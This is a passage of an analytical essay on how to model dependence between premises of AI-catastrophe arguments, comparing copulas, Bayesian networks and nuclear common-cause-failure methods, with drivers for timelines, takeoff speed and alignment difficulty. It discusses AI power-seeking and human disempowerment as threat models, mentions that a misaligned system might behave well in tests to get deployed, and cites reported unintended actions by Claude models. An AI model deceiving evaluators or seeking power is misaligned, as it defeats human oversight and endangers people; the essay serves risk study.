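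The number of pairwise correlations grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that a model with five parameters has ten pairs and a model with ten has 45. For six premises, a single driver with two states requires 13 probabilities, one for the driver and two for each premise, compared with 21 numbers for the marginals and pairwise correlations. Several drivers can require many more, because a premise needs a probability for each combination of the states of the drivers it depends on. The 13 probabilities are also always consistent, since any values between 0 and 1 define a valid joint distribution in the Bayesian network.

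### Learning about the cause

We can update a copula on evidence about the premises themselves. If we learn that the first of the three premises is true, the probability of the second rises from 0.5 to 0.68 in both the Gaussian copula and the driver model. The two methods differ when the evidence is about why the premises might be true.

Suppose that new research leads the modeller to raise the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 80%. In the driver model, this changes one input. Each premise then has probability 0.68, and the probability that all three are true rises from 0.26 to 0.41. The correlation between each pair falls from 0.36 to 0.26, because the driver has become less uncertain.

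A copula alone has no variable for the research finding. The modeller could raise the three marginals to 0.68 by judgement, but would have no particular reason to change the correlations too. With the old normal correlation of 0.54, the probability of all three would be 0.45 instead of 0.41. The error, which is small here, arises because the dependence between premises varies with our uncertainty about the driver, as the previous section showed, while the coefficient stays the same unless the modeller changes it.

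A correlation coefficient also does not distinguish a shared cause from one premise causing another. Power-seeking by deployed systems might make disempowerment more likely by doing damage, or a fast takeoff might cause both. The correlation could be the same in either case, but preventing the power-seeking would help much more if it causes the disempowerment.

Even good data may not settle which of these is happening. Mori compared three explanations for why company defaults cluster in certain years. In the first, all companies share an economic factor. In the second, each default makes further defaults more likely. In the third, contagion starts once any infectious default has occurred and then doesn't get stronger. The shared-factor model best fitted 104 years of default counts, but Mori warned that this didn't prove a common factor caused the clustering, since different mechanisms can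 produce very similar counts. When he then allowed for a changing environment, also adding contagion that builds with each default substantially improved the fit for speculative-grade companies and for all companies together. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such counts, so they must rely much more on direct evidence about causes.

### The unnamed parent in a one-factor copula

The simplest Gaussian copula has a shared cause inside it. Analysts often build the normal variables from one common factor, F, and a separate random term for each event, E. If r is the correlation between the normal variables, the variable for premise i is

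√r × F + √(1 − r) × Eᵢ

F and all the E terms are independent normal variables. Once we know F, nothing else connects the premises, so they are conditionally independent. A premise with marginal probability p then has the probability

Φ[(c − √r × F) ÷ √(1 − r)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and c is the premise's cutoff. The mixture formula from the previous section then gives the probability that all the premises are true, with a driver that varies continuously instead of having two states.

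In the three-premise example, with r at 0.54, each premise has probability 0.5 when F is average, 0.86 when F is one standard deviation below average, and 0.14 when F is one standard deviation above. The low and high values of F play much the same role as "hard" and "easy".

Mori shows that the equivalence is exact for his data. A model in which a normally distributed common factor affects every company gives the same probabilities for the yearly default count as a model in which the default probability varies from year to year for unspecified reasons. *Dependent Defaults and Losses with Factor Copula Models* (2016) defines a one-factor copula by the variables' conditional independence given the factor, whatever the shape of the link between the factor and each variable.

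So a modeller who chooses a one-factor copula over a driver still has a parent node, the unnamed factor F. A named parent can differ from F in three important ways.

Alignment difficulty has a meaning outside the model, so two forecasters can argue about its definition or about whether it affects a given premise. They can't do this with F, a latent variable defined only by its effects on the premises.

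F also follows a bell curve, so middling values are the most common. Someone who thinks that alignment will turn out either hard or easy, with little in between, can give the driver two states instead. Choosing the wrong shape changes the result. For six premises, the table above gives 16% with the bell-shaped factor and 13% with the two-state driver. The link to each premise can also vary. *Dependent Defaults and Losses with Factor Copula Models* allows this too, so the flexibility isn't unique to Bayesian networks, but choosing the links sensibly requires some idea of what the factor is.

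The last difference is that evidence can bear directly on a parent node. Experiments on current AI systems, or the record of earlier alignment methods, can change the probability that alignment is hard before anyone considers the premises. The distribution of F is a convention that no experiment can test.

The one-factor copula becomes a Bayesian network if the modeller names F "alignment difficulty", replaces the bell curve with a distribution chosen with care, and asks how each premise would respond to F. Fifteen freely chosen correlations are harder to convert. With one factor, the normal correlation between two premises is the product of their sensitivities to F, so six sensitivities determine all fifteen correlations. Correlations that don't fit this pattern imply more than one factor, or direct links between premises.

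### Reasons to use a coefficient anyway

A one-factor copula with the same correlation for every pair needs just one number besides the marginals. For six premises that makes seven numbers, compared with 13 for a two-state driver. The copula is a quick way to check whether dependence matters enough to model in detail. If the result barely changes as the correlation goes from 0 to 0.5, the modeller can skip the detailed model.

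A copula also leaves the marginals unchanged. With a driver, each marginal is an average over the driver's states, which may differ from an expert's direct estimate. The modeller then has to decide which judgement to revise. Touzet and colleagues say the defining feature of copulas is that they separate individual probabilities from their dependence, and recommend them when the modeller wants to represent dependence without assuming a cause. They describe Bayesian networks as easier to inspect and audit. But a wrong arrow can mislead as badly as a wrong coefficient, and they warn that the diagram is itself a strong assumption that modellers may struggle to validate.

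People may also have good reason to expect dependence that they can't explain. A forecaster might have noticed that surprises in AI tend to come together, without knowing why. Leaving this dependence out of a model because its cause is unknown would amount to assuming that the correlation is zero, which is probably false.

Another objection, from Jackson and colleagues, is that explicit modelling may introduce new parameters so uncertain that they defeat its purpose. Participants in their workshop also doubted that extra complexity was worthwhile when data are sparse, because a detailed model can look more accurate than it is. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume independence, and that modellers rarely have a justification for this. Touzet and colleagues likewise found that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between events.

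The shared causes in both papers' examples, however, are easy to name. Jackson and colleagues say that a language model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection, so the steps of a cyberattack are correlated. Touzet and colleagues illustrate copulas with advances in AI that strengthen both cyberattacks and cyberdefences. In each case the shared cause is AI capability, which researchers already try to measure. A modeller could make it a parent node and use the measurements as evidence. The objection about uncertain parameters is stronger for drivers such as alignment difficulty, which nobody knows how to measure well. Even there, a modeller who uses a coefficient instead still has to guess its value.

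### Common-cause failures in nuclear risk analysis

Nuclear engineers have faced the same choice for decades and use both methods. A reactor's safety systems often have several identical pumps or generators so that one can fail without causing an accident. This protection is much weaker if something can disable all of them at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines as the failure of two or more items within a specified time because of a single shared cause.

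Zio (2025), in a lecture at the Politecnico di Milano, divides the methods into explicit and implicit ones. Explicit methods put specific root causes, such as earthquakes, fires, floods and shared equipment, into the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Implicit methods use a numerical allowance to cover multiple failures for which the analyst can't identify a clear root cause.

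The simplest way to allow for dependence is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. Suppose each of two pumps fails with probability 0.01 and beta is 0.1. A common cause then disables both pumps with probability 0.001, and each also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.009. The probability that both fail is about 0.00108, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 it would be if the pumps were independent. With a third identical pump, the probability that all fail would still be about 0.001. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the beta-factor model became the usual choice for safety systems because IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, considers it.

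The beta factor is also an unnamed parent, and a crude one. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a guide to fault-tree software, explains that it considers only the failure of single components and the failure of the entire group. The driver in the last row of the earlier table has this all-or-nothing form, which is why it gave six premises the highest joint probability.

American nuclear analysts mostly use more detailed versions. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the alpha-factor model, which uses a database of failures at American plants to estimate how often a failure event disables exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Industry critics complained that these estimates combine all causes, including ones unrelated to the failure under investigation. Researchers therefore calculated separate factors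 for five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. Their starting estimates for environmental causes were two to three times the general ones, while those for "other" causes were about 80% lower.

Splitting the data this way can make the estimates very uncertain. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, found that about a quarter of the resulting estimates had an error factor (usually the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median) above 20, and suggested treating such estimates as undetermined. The data are also becoming scarcer. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. For their routine models, they prefer estimates divided by type of component to estimates divided by cause. Jackson and colleagues' objection therefore applies even in a field with real data, since an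 analyst who knows that causes differ may still lack the evidence to give each its own number.

Naming the cause of a failure isn't simple either. Wishart and colleagues repeat an example in which high humidity makes a pump fail. A steam leak made the room humid, but the pump was vulnerable only because maintenance staff had not sealed its control cabinet properly. The database allows one cause per event, and different records sometimes list different causes for the same failure.

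Even so, Wishart and colleagues want to move failures caused by extreme environmental stress, such as debris clogging a plant's water intake, out of the numerical allowance. In the records for this kind of stress, about 22% of failures in pairs of components affected both, roughly ten times the average for all causes. The standard method treats these as random failures that could follow any initial fault. Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts should instead model them as consequences of the environmental event. The storm or debris then becomes a named cause, and the components are in danger only when it happens. Ma and colleagues take a similar view of digital control systems that operate several pieces of equipment. They recommend modelling those connections explicitly, and distinguish them from the simultaneous failure of redundant controllers.

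A modeller of AI catastrophe could divide the work in the same way, with parent nodes for takeoff speed and alignment difficulty and a small allowance for whatever else the premises share. Suppose that, in both the hard and the easy world, a tenth of each premise's probability comes from an unnamed event that makes every premise true. The probability that three premises are all true then rises only from 0.26 to 0.27, but for six premises it rises from 0.13 to 0.16. In the easy world, the probability that all six are true rises from less than 0.01% to 2%. Nuclear engineers can estimate the fraction to allow from decades of failure records, but a modeller of AI catastrophe would have to rely on judgement.

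## Turning timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty into variables

A modeller who draws an arrow from alignment difficulty to a premise has to define alignment difficulty, list the values it can take and assign each value a probability. In the invented examples so far, the drivers had states called "hard" and "easy" or "fast" and "slow", and the arithmetic worked whatever those words meant. In a real model, if two forecasters mean different things by "hard", the figures they enter in the same table won't be comparable.

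### Four conditions for a usable driver

A driver is usable if it meets four conditions. First, someone could check, at least in hindsight, which of its states was true. Second, its states don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Third, the modeller has evidence for the prior, which is the probability of each state before considering the premises. Fourth, its definition doesn't contain a premise that the driver points to.

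A modeller can easily break the last condition without noticing, for example by defining "alignment is hard" as "developers deploy misaligned systems that go on to seek power". Premise 4, that deployed systems seek power on a large scale, is then almost certain if alignment is hard and impossible if it is easy. The driver adds nothing, because choosing a prior for "hard" already requires the modeller to estimate how likely premise 4 is. The definition would also wrongly count alignment as easy in a world where nobody could align a capable system and every developer therefore refused to release one.

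Premise 3 has a milder form of the same fault. Carlsmith compares safe systems with unsafe ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway", so the premise depends partly on what developers and their customers find attractive. Premise 3 belongs below alignment difficulty in the diagram, as one of its effects.

### Timelines

A timeline forecast needs a milestone, and the choice of milestone can move the date by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation in which AI gradually automates AI research, discusses a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. Machines that outperformed humans at every task could do nearly any job, so the 69-year gap probably comes largely from how respondents read the questions.

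In 2023, a group of research fellows held a workshop on a version of Carlsmith's argument built in the modelling program Analytica. They noted that some forecasters define "transformative AI" by its effect on the world, while others define general AI by its performance on tests. Carlsmith's definition of APS systems instead combines ability with planning and strategic awareness. The fellows doubted that anyone could easily turn forecasts of general AI into forecasts of APS systems. A definition based on effects also conflicts with the fourth condition, because AI can't transform an economy unless people have reasons to deploy it, which is much of premise 2.

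The most direct choice for the timelines variable is the date of the first affordable APS system. Premise 1 is then true if that date falls before 2070 and false otherwise, so its conditional probability table contains only ones and zeros. The modeller can delete premise 1 and read its probability off the timelines variable. Few people have forecast that date, though the AI Futures Project has published many forecasts for its own milestones.

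| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work |
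| Artificial superintelligence | AI exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

TED-AI is the closest match to the AI in Carlsmith's argument. AI that matched top experts at research, strategy and persuasion would nearly meet his condition on abilities, whereas an Automated Coder might be good at little besides programming. Premise 1 would therefore be very likely once TED-AI existed, but the system might still be too expensive or might not pursue plans of its own.

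The states could be "before 2028", "2028 to 2035", "2036 to 2069" and "2070 or later, or never". The last boundary is Carlsmith's deadline, and the first is a date for which forecasters have recently given probabilities. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. All of them also expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027.

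Less than three months earlier, three members of the same group had been more cautious. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder, which is an easier milestone than either of the other two:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
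| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did the most to change Lifland and colleagues' minds. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. In August, even the most aggressive of their simulations had given less than a 4% chance of an effect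 that large by November.

This evidence is strong, but the size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

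Other forecasts give later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, though it predates the evidence from Anthropic.

The record of past forecasts favours moving such dates earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one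 in September 2026. Shorter-range forecasts have done better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction for the top score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Surveys may therefore predict the next year's benchmark scores fairly well but be unreliable about when AI will reach a new milestone.

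Modellers should date whatever prior they adopt. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within about three months. By August, his median had moved to November 2027. The group had also been comparing real progress with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group's August estimate was 70–90%. In November, it judged that AI was speeding up research by as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

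The August forecasts are also conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. A modeller who thinks governments may impose a pause has to move some probability to the later states or add political response as another parent node.

### What timelines affect

Besides premise 1, timelines also affect premises 3 and 4, because alignment researchers get less done if AI arrives sooner. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) roughly estimates the size of this effect. Its author guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On these guesses, the risk would be 45% if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and 25% if it arrived in 2047.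 The author called the inputs very uncertain.

Other considerations suggest that short timelines could lower the risk. If AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble today's systems, so researchers will learn more about it from experiments on those systems. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system could take over automated factories, weapons and power grids more easily than ones that need human workers, and that automated ones may be much more common by the time APS systems exist. That would make premise 5, lasting disempowerment, more likely with long timelines. But he also expects better defences by then, some of them using AI, so it is unclear whether longer timelines would raise or lower the probability of premise 5.

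Delay would leave more time for other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, before an aligned superintelligence could help prevent them. This affects the total risk to humanity, but none of Carlsmith's six premises covers it, so a modeller should not include it in their probability tables.

### Takeoff speed

The word "takeoff" covers several variables. Carlsmith starts with the transition from one level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one, and separates five things that people say about it:

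- The transition takes little time (fast takeoff).
- It goes much faster than past trends would have suggested (discontinuous takeoff).
- It leaves one actor with far more powerful AI than anyone else (concentrated takeoff).
- AI-driven feedback produces explosive growth (intelligence explosion).
- A particular system repeatedly improves itself (recursive self-improvement).

Any of these can occur without some of the others. A takeoff could be fast but still follow earlier trends and be spread evenly over many companies. People who expected it could prepare, which they could not do for an equally fast takeoff that broke the trend. An intelligence explosion is one possible cause of a fast takeoff, so a diagram should show it as a parent of speed rather than include it in the definition of speed.

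As the first section explained, a fast takeoff makes both premise 4 and premise 5 more likely. Concentration may make premise 4 less likely, since Carlsmith argues that the more actors can build APS systems, the greater the chance that one of them is careless. But it makes premise 5 more likely, because if a single actor's AI does seek power, nobody else has comparable AI to resist it with.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that premises 1 to 3 are true and that takeoff is equally likely to be concentrated or spread out. Premise 4 has probability 0.5 if takeoff is concentrated and 0.8 if it is spread out. Given premise 4, premise 5 has probability 0.6 if takeoff is concentrated and 0.3 if it is spread out. The probability that both premises hold is the average of 0.30 and 0.24, or 0.27. Multiplying their average probabilities, 0.65 and 0.45, gives 0.29. The premises' shared dependence on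 concentration therefore puts the joint probability slightly below the product, whereas their shared dependence on speed puts it above. A modeller who combines concentration and speed into one variable called "fast takeoff" will get a mixture of the two effects, and readers won't be able to tell from the table how much each contributed.

The simplest definition of takeoff speed is the time between two milestones, which in most published forecasts are the Automated Coder and superintelligence. The variable's states could be "under one year", "one to three years" and "longer, or never". In December 2025, Lifland gave these roughly 30%, 30% and 40%, according to the AI Futures Project. With his settings, the simulation alone gave 26%, 17% and 57%. He moved probability towards faster takeoffs mainly because the simulation leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy,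 and because companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing power. These probabilities apply only if the Automated Coder arrives, since otherwise there is no takeoff to time.

Much of the disagreement over speed is about a feedback loop. Better AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The simulation's outcome depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Consider successive doublings in how much AI speeds up research, and suppose the first takes six months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the first ten take

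6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 19 months

and even an endless series would fit into 20 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the first ten take about 13 years. In the simulation's median case the factor was 1.2, counting only improvements in taste. It was below 1 in 38% of runs and below 0.7 in 17%. Growth in computing power makes takeoff faster than these factors alone imply.

Evidence since then points in both directions. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed the simulation to reflect that a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. METR's findings at Anthropic then suggested that the loop was already running. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that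 the METR team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it. Better AI might remove that bottleneck, so the study is better evidence about 2026 than about the years after full automation. A prior above Lifland's 30% for "under one year" now seems reasonable, but no published figure establishes how far above.

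Takeoff speed is a parent of premises 4 and 5, but people dispute how strongly it affects them. Carlsmith gives three reasons to doubt the usual view that a slow takeoff brings warning shots, which then lead to solutions. First, people may see the problem without being able to solve it, or may train away the visible behaviour and leave the underlying goal in place. Second, more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect, so warnings may become rarer even if alignment hasn't improved. Third, some developers may carry on for profit or advantage, much as countries kept emitting greenhouse gases after scientists had agreed on the danger. A slow takeoff also gives more actors time to build APS systems. A modeller who finds these points persuasive should give premises 4 and 5 more similar probabilities under fast and slow takeoff.

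### Alignment difficulty

The essay on timelines and existential risk measures difficulty by the number of years until alignment is solved. It would consider alignment solved when the risk from the transition to superintelligence falls to something like 1 in 1,000, and it estimates that this would take about 50 years. But this definition depends on the risk of catastrophe, which is the conclusion of the whole argument. Slower takeoff or better containment would lower that risk, and so would make alignment easier by this definition even without any progress on alignment itself.

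Calendar years are also a poor unit for difficulty. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes that progress depends on the number of researchers working on the problem, which has been growing. AI may soon do much of the work. It is safer to define difficulty as an amount of research, such as the work still needed, as of a stated date, before developers can build a TED-AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways on any input it would meet in use. The states could be "existing methods are enough", "up to a decade of work by the alignment researchers of 2026" and "more than that, or impossible". The work in the second state might take only a year or two if AI did most of it.

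This definition is harder to check than a date. If a method fails badly, everyone will learn that it was not enough, but success is less informative. Carlsmith warns that a capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well in tests so that it gets deployed. Decades without a disaster could mean that alignment was easy or that containment worked. To tell which, researchers would need some way to inspect a system's goals directly.

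There is little evidence for a prior on alignment difficulty. The essay cites one survey of AI risk in which experts gave human-level AI an 18% chance, on average, of causing an existential catastrophe, and another with a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. These estimates of the outcome already include timelines, takeoff and everything else, so using them as a prior for difficulty would count those things twice. The statement by Lifland and colleagues that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher has a similar problem. It compares the amount of work with the time available, so someone could agree with it because they think alignment is hard or because they expect such a system in 2027.

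The behaviour of current systems is more direct evidence of how hard alignment is. In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions by its Claude models in tests and internal use. AI Forecast Ledger lists among them a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a homicide and incomplete visa applications submitted on a government website. Such incidents count against the claim that existing methods already make AI do what its developers want. They are weak evidence about power-seeking, and we would expect mistakes of this kind even if alignment needs only modest further work. If the incidents had, say, a 90% probability if alignment is hard and 70% if it is easy, they would raise a 50% prior that it is hard only to about 56%. Until better evidence exists, a modeller should report results for several priors on difficulty.

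Alignment difficulty is a parent of premises 3, 4 and 5. It also links the safety of systems built by developers who never communicate. Carlsmith mentions ease of alignment as one reason safety could be correlated across developers, since they all face the same technical problem.

The effect of alignment difficulty on deployment is disputed. Developers won't knowingly release an AI that ignores instructions or cheats in obvious ways, because it is of little use, so in that respect hard alignment protects people. The danger comes from systems that pass every test and misbehave later. A modeller can therefore separate the difficulty of getting good behaviour in testing from the difficulty of keeping it after deployment. The first makes release less likely, while the second makes premise 4 more likely but has little effect on release, because nobody sees it in time.

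### Splitting premise 3 and naming the worlds

The fellows at the 2023 workshop ran into the same ambiguity. Several wanted to split premise 3 into how likely people are to build misaligned APS systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. The fellows took "alignment is hard" to mean that at least one APS system is misaligned and that any given one has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. On that reading, premise 3 can be true even if careful developers in the lead have aligned systems and reckless competitors don't. The fellows also wanted the model to show how detecting misalignment would change decisions about deployment.

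This made the later premises hard to judge. To give a single probability for premise 4, the fellows had to consider several kinds of world. In some, people had already deployed aligned APS systems for defence, or warning shots had led to a strong response without such systems. In others, a misaligned system appeared without warning and improved too quickly for any response, or takeoff was slow but every system was misaligned. The fellows then had to weight each world by its probability and add up the results in their heads. Even the threshold of a trillion dollars' damage fitted some of these worlds badly, because an AI that took power through quiet manipulation might do little visible damage first.

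A Bayesian network can do the weighting for them. Warning shots and aligned competitors become variables between the three drivers and the premises. Takeoff speed is a parent of warning shots, and alignment difficulty is a parent of aligned competitors. An expert then answers narrower questions, such as how likely large-scale power-seeking is if takeoff is fast and there are no warning shots or aligned competitors. If takeoff speed, warning shots and aligned competitors have two states each, there are eight such questions for premise 4, where Carlsmith's list has one. Each question is easier to think about, but the expert may have no better evidence for eight answers than for one.

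### Do short timelines go with fast takeoff?

The simplest network treats timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty as independent. Most forecasters would reject this for timelines and takeoff speed, but they disagree on whether shorter timelines make a fast takeoff more or less likely.

In the AI Futures Model, runs in which AI arrives early also tend to have fast takeoffs. In the December 2025 version, 17% of all runs had a doubling factor below 0.7, compared with 35% of runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Runs with such strong feedback were therefore about twice as likely as the average run to reach that milestone in 2027. The AI Futures Project explains that some settings make automation more powerful both before and after coding is fully automated, which brings the milestone forward and speeds up the takeoff that follows. It also cites the modellers' assumption that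 fast improvement in coding tends to accompany fast improvement in research taste. The correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff is therefore partly a result of that assumption.

Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, wasn't sure that the correlation was right. Part of him expected takeoff to be extremely fast if timelines are long, because the world will have vast amounts of computing power by then and the first methods to cross the threshold will probably use it wastefully. Researchers could then make large gains quickly by using the same chips more efficiently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this spare capacity a hardware overhang, and Carlsmith cites it as a way for takeoff to be fast without a feedback loop. On this argument, short timelines go with slower takeoff because there is less spare hardware to exploit.

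Which argument is stronger depends largely on why AI is late. If it is late because research ideas are hard to find, they will probably still be hard to find once AI arrives, and takeoff will be slow. If companies keep buying chips but lack one important idea, or a government halts training while chip factories keep running, the overhang grows and takeoff could be abrupt when progress resumes. If AI is late because investors stop paying for chips, there is no large overhang.

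A single arrow from timelines to takeoff speed blends these cases. A better diagram makes the strength of the feedback loop a parent of both timelines and takeoff speed, and adds an arrow from timelines to spare hardware and another from spare hardware to takeoff speed. The two routes have opposite signs and might roughly cancel, leaving timelines and takeoff speed almost uncorrelated. A modeller who then treated them as independent would start with about the right probabilities, but would get the wrong ones after learning something about the routes. News of stronger feedback should make both short timelines and fast takeoff more likely, as METR's report did for many forecasters.

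Some correlation between timelines and takeoff speed comes purely from how they are defined. If timelines end at TED-AI but takeoff starts at the Automated Coder, the period between those milestones counts towards both. Anything that shortens it brings TED-AI forward and speeds up takeoff. Measuring takeoff from TED-AI removes the overlap but leaves fewer published forecasts to draw on.

### Arrows to and from alignment difficulty

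If alignment difficulty is the amount of work required, a shorter timeline reduces how much of that work gets done without changing the difficulty itself. Time pressure is therefore not a reason to draw an arrow from timelines to difficulty. The modeller can instead add a variable for whether researchers finish in time, with timelines, takeoff speed and difficulty as its parents, and draw an arrow from that variable to premise 3.

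The timeline and difficulty parents interact. If we start from the essay's guess of a 50% risk in 2022 and assume each year of research lowers it by one percentage point, moving arrival from 2027 to 2047 lowers the risk from 45% to 25%. At two points a year, the same delay lowers it from 40% to zero, and at a fifth of a point, from 49% to 45%. Twenty more years therefore lower the risk a lot if the problem is moderately hard and very little if it is nearly intractable. The model needs a table with a row for each combination of timeline and difficulty, because a single figure for each parent's effect could not express this interaction.

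Timelines might still affect difficulty itself if AI built in the 2050s works quite differently from AI built in 2027. Difficulty may also affect timelines. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development because they think companies are not on track to align the systems they are about to build. If governments or companies took that advice, a hard alignment problem would lengthen timelines. A Bayesian network can't contain arrows in both directions, since they would form a loop, so the modeller has to choose one or split a driver by date. For example, difficulty as people perceive it in 2027 could affect when TED-AI arrives, and the date of arrival could affect how difficult that system is to align.

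## Where the conditional probabilities come from

The main drawback of a Bayesian network is that someone has to supply a probability for every row of every table. A true-or-false premise with k parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities if each parent has two states, and 3ᵏ if each has three.

| Number of parents | Two states each | Three states each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 |
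| 4 | 16 | 81 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 |

The previous section suggested four states for timelines and three each for takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. If a modeller makes all three drivers parents of premises 3, 4 and 5, each premise needs 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 probabilities. The three premises together need 108, whereas Carlsmith gave three. This total excludes the rows in which an earlier premise is false. A fourth driver with three states would raise it to 324.

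Experts find it tiring to fill in even much smaller tables. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks built at the research organisation SaferAI. In the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, ten quantities each had one parent with five states, so a full set required 50 estimates from each expert. Two rounds of estimates took weeks or months. Giving each quantity a second parent with five states would have raised the number to 250. Murray and colleagues mention this growth as a reason for using only one parent per quantity, and suggest that later models could add latent variables to limit it.

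### Filling a table from fewer numbers

A modeller can shrink the tables by putting a variable between the drivers and the premises. If the three drivers affect premises 3, 4 and 5 only through whether researchers finish their alignment work in time, that variable needs 36 probabilities and each premise needs two, for a total of 42 instead of 108. But a fast takeoff probably also affects the premises in another way, because it leaves less time to contain a failure.

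Another economy, called noisy-OR, keeps all the arrows but calculates most of the table. It treats each parent as a possible cause that is either present or absent. Each cause that is present has its own chance of making the premise true, and the premise is false only if all of them fail:

P(premise true) = 1 − (1 − q₀) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × ...

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the chances for the causes that are present, and q₀ covers causes outside the diagram. Suppose hard alignment would produce large-scale power-seeking with probability 0.6, a fast takeoff with probability 0.3 and a crowded field of developers with probability 0.2, and that q₀ is 0.1. If all three causes are present, premise 4 has probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.80. The modeller has to supply only four numbers instead of eight, and with ten parents would supply 11 instead of 1,024.

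Noisy-OR assumes the causes work separately, so one doesn't change the strength of another. In this example, a fast takeoff raises the probability of power-seeking from 0.1 to 0.37 even if alignment is easy and the field isn't crowded. But Carlsmith thinks speed matters because it leaves less time to correct alignment failures, and if alignment is easy there should be few failures to correct. A modeller who agrees should write out the full table for takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, and use noisy-OR only for causes that are separate.

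Ranked nodes are an alternative for drivers with ordered states, such as slow, medium and fast. Each state covers an equal share of a scale from 0 to 1, so these three have midpoints of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The modeller gives each parent a weight, takes the weighted average of the parents' positions, and centres a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1, on that average. The probability that a premise is true is the share of the area under the curve that lies above 0.5.

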